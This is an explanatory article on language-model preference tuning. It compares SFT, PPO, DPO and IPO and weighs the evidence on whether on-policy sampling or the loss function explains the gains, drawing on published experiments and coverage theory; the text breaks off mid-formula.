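# On-policy sampling or the loss function: where the gains of preference tuning come from

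## What preference tuning changes, compared with supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers, often written by people. Preference tuning usually comes next. A person or another model compares pairs of answers and judges which is better, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. The two best-known methods are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons directly. Ivison, Wang and colleagues noted in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Claude all went through preference tuning.

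Preference-tuned models usually score higher than models trained only to imitate good answers. PPO, a preference-tuning method, differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in at least three ways that could contribute to the gain. It trains on answers the model has just written, whereas SFT uses a fixed set of answers. Its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) makes worse answers less likely as well as making better ones more likely. It also uses a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Researchers disagree about which of these differences matters most, and the disagreement is hard to follow without the formulas.

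### The supervised loss

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor for each token, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training*:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

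Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, made up of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The probability of each token $y_t$ depends on the prompt and on the answer's earlier tokens, written $y_{<t}$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the literature uses this term for the language model being trained.

SFT takes a dataset $\mathcal D$ of prompts with good answers and minimises

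$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ means an average over the dataset. The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, not the prompt, a convention stated in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024). Each step makes the dataset's answers more probable. Since probabilities add up to one, other answers must become less probable, but the loss does not specify which ones. This loss is positive-only, meaning that it never marks an answer as bad.

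### From comparisons to a reward

A preference dataset holds triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$: a prompt, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. In the pipeline that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. To turn such choices into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in reward:

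$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, learns to reproduce the labellers' choices by minimising

$$\mathcal L_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

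Developers often build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token.

The policy then has to earn a high reward without changing too much. The standard objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

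$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of preference tuning, usually straight after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

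The objective is an average over $y\sim\pi_\theta$, answers that the current model writes. It is therefore defined in terms of the model's own samples, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it.

### REINFORCE and PPO

The model writes in discrete tokens, so the reward cannot simply pass back through the answer as an ordinary training signal would. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, gets around this. It draws an answer, scores it, and changes the parameters by

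$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the reward with the KL price already deducted, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward so far. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make answer $y$ more probable.

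SFT follows the same gradient but gives every answer a weight of one. REINFORCE changes both where $y$ comes from and how it is weighted. Suppose the model writes three answers with rewards 3, 2 and 1, and the baseline is their average, 2. The weights are then +1, 0 and −1, so the update pushes the probability of the best answer up and that of the worst answer down, while the middle answer contributes nothing. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the downward push a negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common in training models to reason, similarly draws a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.

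PPO refines REINFORCE so that training can use the same samples for several updates. After the first update the samples are slightly out of date, because an older policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ wrote them. PPO corrects for this token by token with the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

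The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better token $t$ turned out than expected, usually using an additional network. The clip cuts the ratio off at $1\pm\epsilon$. Once a good token's probability has risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, raising it further does not improve the objective, and neither does lowering a bad token's probability below $1-\epsilon$ times its original value. PPO can therefore train on samples from a slightly older policy, but the clip limits how much the policy can learn from them. PPO also needs a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the network that estimates the advantage).

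### DPO and IPO

DPO reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the KL-penalised objective, that its best possible policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

The optimal policy is the reference model, reweighted towards high reward. The factor $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is hopeless to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

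$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. The policy can therefore stand in for the reward model. Write $h_\theta$ for how far the policy has widened the gap between chosen and rejected answer, compared with the reference model:

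$$h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is then the reward-model loss with $\beta h_\theta$ in place of the difference in rewards:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Its gradient shows what a training step does:

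$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps against this gradient, so the first term in the inner bracket pushes the policy towards the chosen answer, as SFT does, and the second pushes it away from the rejected answer with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ starts at one half, when the policy and reference model are identical, and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of $h_\theta=10$, it is about 0.27. The loss is contrastive, so it rewards only the gap and does not require the chosen answer to become more probable in absolute terms.

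There is a weakness in letting the gap grow. If one answer wins every comparison in the data, the DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\theta$ goes to infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the penalty for leaving the reference model stops binding. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point this out, and propose a loss with a finite target instead. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), minimises, up to a constant factor,

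$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of regularisation and plays the part of $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$ the target gap is 5, meaning that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one should grow about 148-fold over the reference model. Below the target, IPO pushes in the same direction as DPO. Above it, the push reverses.

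### Where the answers come from

These losses do not determine where the answers come from. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model during training. Off-policy data come from any other distribution, such as another model, a human writer or an older copy of the same model. Offline data are answers collected before training began, whatever their source.

The terms "offline" and "off-policy" overlap and are easy to confuse. Suppose a model writes a set of answer pairs and then trains on them. The data are offline. They match the policy at the first update but are off-policy after that, because training changes the policy. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of mismatch between the data and the policy. An initial shift exists when another model wrote the data. A gradual shift grows during training,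 even when the starting model wrote all the data. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues partly reduce the initial shift by first running SFT on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model, but this does not address the gradual shift.

Semi-online training falls between offline and fully online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the answers. At $s=1$, every batch comes from the latest model, so training is fully online. At $s=10$, the answers come from a copy up to nine updates old. At $s=\infty$, the copy never changes and training is offline, but it uses the starting model's own answers, which is a milder case than training on answers from another source.

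Papers define "offline" and "off-policy" differently. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "offline" only for answers that came with a dataset, and "off-policy" for answers that the model wrote just before training. Zhao and colleagues classify methods only by who generated the answers, and treat offline versus online separately. Two papers that report opposite results for "off-policy DPO" may therefore have run different experiments.

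### Two choices, four kinds of method

The loss and the source of the answers are separate choices. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one loss, IPO, in two versions that share every hyperparameter and differ only in the sampler. One draws its pairs from a fixed dataset, the other from the current policy. In the general recipe that Guo and colleagues give for the online version, the current model generates two answers, a judge picks the better one, the model takes one step on any pairwise loss, and the process repeats. The gradient leaves out the samples' dependence on the parameters $\theta$, so each step is the same calculation as in offline training.

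SFT can also be done online. In *RAFT* (2023), Dong, Xiong and colleagues repeat three steps: sample $K$ answers to each prompt from the current model, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune on the answers kept. Best-of-$N$ training is the generic name for fine-tuning on the top answer out of $N$. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) also alternates between generating answers and fine-tuning on the ones that pass a filter, and *Beyond Human Data* (2023) presents a simplified version for mathematics and code.

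Crossing the two choices gives four cells, filled in here largely along the lines of Tajwar and colleagues' classification.

| | Offline data | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive-only loss** | SFT on the chosen answers of a preference dataset | Online SFT: RAFT, ReST, best-of-N training |
| **Loss with a negative gradient** | Offline DPO, offline IPO | Online DPO, online IPO, REINFORCE, GRPO, PPO |

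The usual comparison, SFT against PPO, goes from the top left cell to the bottom right and changes both the sampler and the loss, so it can't separate their effects. Comparisons within a row change only the sampler, and comparisons within a column change only the loss, so in principle they can show the effect of each.

The methods don't fit the table exactly. RAFT and ReST usually take many steps on a batch before sampling again, so they are strictly semi-online, as is PPO to a smaller degree. PPO also has no natural offline version, which is one reason Tang and colleagues studied IPO instead. Moving down the left-hand column changes the training data as well as the loss function, because DPO also learns from the rejected answers, which SFT on chosen answers discards.

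The two rows are nearly equivalent when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is no KL term. REINFORCE without a baseline then gives each correct sample a weight of one and the rest zero, which is online SFT on the correct answers. Adding a baseline gives wrong answers negative weights, but, as Ahmadian and colleagues note, it leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise. This holds only for fresh samples. On offline or reused answers, subtracting a baseline also changes the average direction of the update, so the negative gradient does more than reduce noise. How much the loss matters may therefore depend on the sampler, and a full answer requires comparing all four cells.

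### What else changes between published comparisons

Even a comparison along one row or column can mislead, because other factors tend to change with the one under study. Ivison and colleagues name four components that vary between papers: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used to train the policy. The term "online" covers several of these without naming them.

The labeller is the easiest difference to overlook. Offline datasets often contain human judgements, but it is impractical to have a person label samples at every training step, so online methods use a reward model, a language model as judge, or a program that checks the answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the offline methods learned from existing human preferences, while PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the one being trained, labelled the online pairs. If the online version wins, the cause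 could be the fresh samples or the larger model's judgement. Tang and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by training the online judge on the same preference pairs that the offline method used. A stricter control would also use that judge to relabel the offline pairs.

Replacing a dataset with the model's own samples changes the author, average quality and variety of the answers all at once. If the old dataset came from a weak model, the new answers may help simply because they are better. If it came from a stronger model, the comparison is biased against on-policy sampling. Coverage, meaning how much of the space of relevant answers the training data represent, can change as well. Dong and colleagues motivate RAFT by arguing that a model can learn the best behaviour from a fixed dataset only if the dataset contains it, and that there are too many possible answers to guarantee this.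 The 2026 survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* likewise ties DPO's difficulties to datasets with limited coverage. An experiment needs offline answers of similar quality and variety to show that a gain comes from on-policy sampling itself.

Experimenters also have to choose how to pair answers. Given six answers from one model, they can train on the best against the worst, or on two chosen at random. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* treats these as separate settings. The best-worst pair gives a contrastive loss a clearer difference, and the random pair perhaps a more typical one, but both pairs come from the same model.

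Comparisons also need to match the amount of training, which can be counted in updates, answers or compute. An online run trains on new answers at every step, while an offline run of the same length may go through its dataset several times. RAFT generates $K$ answers for each one it trains on, whereas online DPO with two samples per prompt trains on both. Runs with equal numbers of updates can therefore differ in the number of answers, and runs matched on either count can differ in compute. Online methods can also use prompts that have no labelled answers, which widens the training set independently of the loss. An experimenter has to fix one of these quantities and report the others, because otherwise a method may win by having more training data.

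The last change is how far the policy moves from the reference model. A reward model, or a finite set of preference pairs, only approximates what people want, and the approximation becomes less reliable the further the policy moves to satisfy it. Quality can rise for a while and then fall as training exploits the approximation's errors, which researchers call over-optimisation. If two methods stop at different distances from the reference model, the better score may reflect only where each run ended. Setting the same $\beta$ does not fix this, since $\beta$ and $\tau$ enter the losses differently and the same value can lead to quite different amounts of movement. Tang and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the reference model.

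Of two policies at the same KL distance, one may have moved towards better answers and the other mostly towards longer ones, which some judges favour. Guo and colleagues checked for this length effect by sorting answers into six groups by length and comparing the human quality scores within each group.

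## The case that training on the model's own samples explains the gains

People judge a model by the answers it writes. SFT and offline DPO adjust the probabilities of answers in a fixed dataset, which changes the model's own answers only indirectly. On-policy training works directly on what the model currently writes. If the model pads its summaries, the padding appears in the samples, the judge marks it down and it becomes rarer. If training then introduces a new fault, the next batch of samples exposes that too. A fixed dataset corrects such faults only if its answers happen to contain them. On this view, PPO beats SFT mainly because it trains on the model's own current samples, and an offline loss such as DPO should improve a great deal when it is applied to them too.

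### Early results with online DPO, IPO and SLiC

Guo and colleagues tested that prediction in early 2024 on three contrastive losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap between them passes a fixed margin. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Human raters compared the online and offline versions of each method on TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts.

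| Loss | Online version better | Tie | Offline version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO 58.6% to 20.2% on helpfulness dialogues and 60.3% to 3.8% on harmlessness. On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising and overtook offline DPO's after step 4,000.

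These margins overstate the effect of sampling, because the online pairs also had a different judge, the much larger PaLM 2-L. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with PaLM 2-XS, a judge no bigger than the policy, online DPO won only 35.8% of automatic comparisons with offline DPO, down from 82.1%. Human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.41 out of 5 for online DPO with the weak judge and 3.46 for offline DPO, which used older samples with human labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which experimented with a weak teacher and a 3-billion-parameter policy, similarly warns that online training may disappoint unless the reward model keeps learning from the policy's new answers.

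### One loss with two samplers

Tang and colleagues removed most of this problem. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model, built with Google's T5X software, to predict which answer people prefer, using four public sets of preference pairs: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chat arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. They then used this "golden" model in place of human judgement, first to relabel every pair and later to evaluate the finished policies.

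The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online run first trained a "proxy" preference model, also of 770 million parameters, on the same pairs. It then trained the policy with the same IPO loss on the policy's own samples, which the proxy judged.

Several details of this design favoured offline training. The offline labels came from the golden model itself, while the online labels came from a smaller, less accurate imitation of it. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths offline and pooled the results, but used a single setting online. They had also run SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers of every pair, so the starting model already wrote answers much like those in the datasets. This leaves little of the initial shift that Guo and colleagues describe, so any gap has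 to come mostly from the gradual shift as training moves the policy away from its data.

The score was the win rate against a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts, plotted against KL divergence from the starting model. In both online and offline runs, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At equal KL divergence the online runs generally scored higher, and their best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for Chat arena and harmlessness. The result seems odd because the online judge was trained on the same pairs the offline run used, and critics of the sampling explanation object that sampling adds no information.

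### Testing the other explanations

Greater variety in the answers can't by itself explain why online data work better than offline data. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair that an online run had generated and labelled, then training a new policy on the saved pairs. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the same starting policy and the same batches give the same updates. Replaying them in random order gave little improvement over the ordinary offline dataset, even though the prompts, answers and labels were identical. Shuffling destroys the match between data and policy, so that an early policy trains on answers that only a much later one would write, and a later policy on answers from an early one.

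Slight shuffling did not hurt performance, which fell only once the order was well mixed. Since the samples don't have to come from the exact current model, semi-online DPO could work. Chat arena was an exception to the main result, because fully shuffled data came close to matching the online run. For that dataset, the choice of responses mattered more than their order.

But shuffling also moves the weak answers from the start of the online run into the later stages of training, where they may do damage. If weak answers were the problem, offline training should do well on pairs from a strong policy. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both answers of every pair, had the golden model label them, and trained offline for 20,000 steps. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that wrote the data. The contrastive loss can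 explain this, because it teaches the policy which of two excellent answers is slightly better but doesn't reward it for writing answers like either of them.

The proxy's greater accuracy as a judge is another possible explanation for the gains, but accuracy did not translate into good writing. A policy trained with IPO also acts as a classifier, predicting that people will prefer whichever answer has gained more probability relative to the reference model. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the preference dataset, and the proxy models reached 70% to 90% on their training data. Among offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote the best answers but classified the fixed dataset with slightly under 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

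In all the runs of this test, the chosen answers in the preference dataset became *less* probable during training, and the fall was steepest offline. This helps to explain the test's other results. The loss can improve even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start at a probability of 1%, and training cuts them to 0.1% and 0.001%. The chosen answer is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has improved, but almost 2% of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair, which the pair gives no information about. With on-policy data, some of those answers soon appear in new samples and the judge can assess them, whereas offline training has no such check.

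Tang and colleagues tested whether the contrastive loss, rather than the offline data, explains offline training's weaker results. They switched to a positive-only loss, "best-of-2", which fine-tunes on the better answer of each pair and discards the other. The online version still beat the offline one, except on Chat arena, where offline did as well or slightly better. But the shuffled online data now matched online training across the range of KL divergence that this loss reached. This is evidence against a simple sampling explanation, because the benefit came from the answers themselves, whenever the model received them. Under IPO, the benefit also depended on when the model received them, so the importance of on-policy sampling depends on the loss. In practice, the shuffled dataset doesn't remove the need for online training, because producing it requires a complete online run.

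The last of the five explanations was that small models exaggerate the problem. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy. Larger policies generally reached higher peak scores, though less clearly on Chat arena. On two of the three tasks tested, policies trained on the shuffled data closed much of their gap to online training as they grew, so coverage explains more of the difference in larger models. The ordinary offline runs also narrowed the gap, but more slowly. The largest policy here is small by current standards, and the trend does not clearly show whether the gap eventually disappears.

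After rejecting most of the rival explanations, Tang and colleagues looked for properties that make offline data better. They built pairs of answers from three sources: the SFT model, the online policy after 800 steps, and the online policy after 4,000 steps. Answers from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies differ greatly in quality, but pairing them did not help, and neither did high absolute quality. Replacing one side of the pair with an answer from the SFT model helped most. The original preference pairs, which resemble the SFT model's answers by construction, were also hard to beat. Offline data therefore work best when they resemble the first batch of an online run.

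### Comparisons that include PPO

If on-policy sampling explained all the gains, DPO on the model's own samples should perform about as well as PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In each round of iterative DPO, the latest model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

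| Task and measure | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF), score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
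| CodeContests programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The first three rows show results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the programming rows show results for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. On dialogue, training DPO on the model's own samples closed a little over 60% of its gap to PPO, roughly as the sampling explanation would predict. On SafeRLHF, it closed the safety gap but none of the helpfulness gap. In programming, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model it started from, even though running programs against tests gives nearly perfect labels.

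The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. For many APPS problems the model wrote no correct program, so Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which made those pairs only half on-policy. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that the source of the answers explains all of PPO's advantage.

Sampling from its own policy does not guarantee that PPO works well either. Xu and colleagues' first PPO setup solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's rate. Normalising the advantages raised that to 38.1%, about level with SFT. Much larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy brought it to the 44.4% in the table. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also found that every online method except PPO levelled off above offline DPO.

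### Why offline losses need wider coverage

The experiments don't explain why a contrastive loss should go wrong on a fixed dataset when PPO, which in theory optimizes the same objective, does not. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second.

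| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Preference data | chosen | rejected | absent |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the policy's probabilities of the first two answers. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\right).$$

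The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy that puts 90% of its probability on the third answer, about which there are no data, therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's objective excludes that policy, because each sample of the third answer would have an infinite KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove a general version: every policy that PPO can reach by training on a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on it, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. In their small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was missing from the data.

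Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), object that this construction is too easy because it needs one answer to win with certainty, which under the Bradley-Terry model means an infinite difference in reward, and because it lets DPO's implied reward be arbitrarily wrong. They rebuild the example with bounded rewards and a DPO policy whose implied reward is too low by only a small amount $\delta$ on each of the two answers in the data. The policy's probabilities for those two answers then sum to $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ instead of 1, and the remainder goes to the third answer. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, that remainder is 9.5%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective that DPO was supposed to maximise.

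To say how much data would prevent this, Song and colleagues define two kinds of coverage. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

The preference pairs come from the reference model, so the condition means that no policy may favour an answer that the data would almost never contain. Local coverage asks for the same bound, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$, but only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. Let $J$ be the true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model. The guarantees are then

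$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})\le O\big(C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the result of optimising a reward model online, as PPO tries to do. Without global coverage, DPO and IPO have no guarantee of any kind.

Global coverage is unrealistic for language models. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and answers of exactly 50 tokens, there are about $10^{224}$ possible answers, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least that large, since some policy always gives the reference model's least likely answer. Online training needs only local coverage because its policy stays close to the reference model. The optimised policy must score at least as well on its own objective as the reference model, which has a KL penalty of zero. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and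 $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over the reference model, so the KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20. Even then, $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ can be large, because a few answers can become far more likely than they were under the reference model without adding much to the KL divergence.

That proof relies on a penalty computed on the policy's own samples and a reward model with bounded scores, and DPO has neither. According to the proof, part of online training's advantage therefore comes from the separate reward model.

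Real language models also differ from these examples. They give every answer some probability, so the penalties are large instead of infinite. Their answers are also related, so learning from one good answer usually makes similar ones more likely. Song and colleagues show, for a simple linear model, that this can let DPO raise the probability of the best answer even when the dataset lacks it, while lowering the probability of every answer in the dataset. The theory shows that offline training lacks protection against bad outcomes, but experiments are needed to measure how often they happen.

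*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap that Tang and colleagues measured to faulty regularisation. According to its analysis, offline data give too much weight to answers that the reference model would rarely write, and this distortion grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

If the missing penalty is the problem, restoring it should help even without new labels. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) restores it. HyPO applies the DPO loss to the offline pairs and samples additional, unlabelled answers from the current policy, which it uses only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. With Llama 3 8B on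 AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

So some of the benefit of on-policy samples comes from keeping the policy near its starting point, which requires no feedback on the new answers. HyPO still scored below PPO on summarisation. Song and colleagues say their theory may therefore be incomplete, and suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better.

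### How on-policy training improves its own data

Coverage in that analysis is fixed before training starts. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes as the policy learns. In each round of its version of online DPO, the current policy writes $n$ pairs of responses, an oracle labels them, and a new policy is fitted to those pairs.

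They describe each answer by a fixed list of numerical features and each policy by a vector $\theta$ of weights on those features, so that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is the feature list. The target policy has weights $\theta^*$, and $r_k$ bounds the distance from $\theta^*$ after round $k$. A comparison reveals a lot about the weights only if the two answers differ in features that matter to the target policy. The coverage $C(r)$ measures how badly a policy at distance up to $r$ can fail to produce such differences. It equals 1 at the target and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. The central result, with constants and logarithms gathered into $A$, is

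$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k).$$

A policy closer to the target generates more informative pairs, which bring the next policy closer still. In the worst case $C(r)=e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 3 and $A/n=0.01$, the distance falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12 over four rounds. An offline learner always has the coverage of the starting model. With the same constant and the same total number of pairs, it would reach a distance of only 1.0, and would need about 265 batches to reach 0.12.

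In general, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target when the starting distance is at most $R$, an offline learner needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

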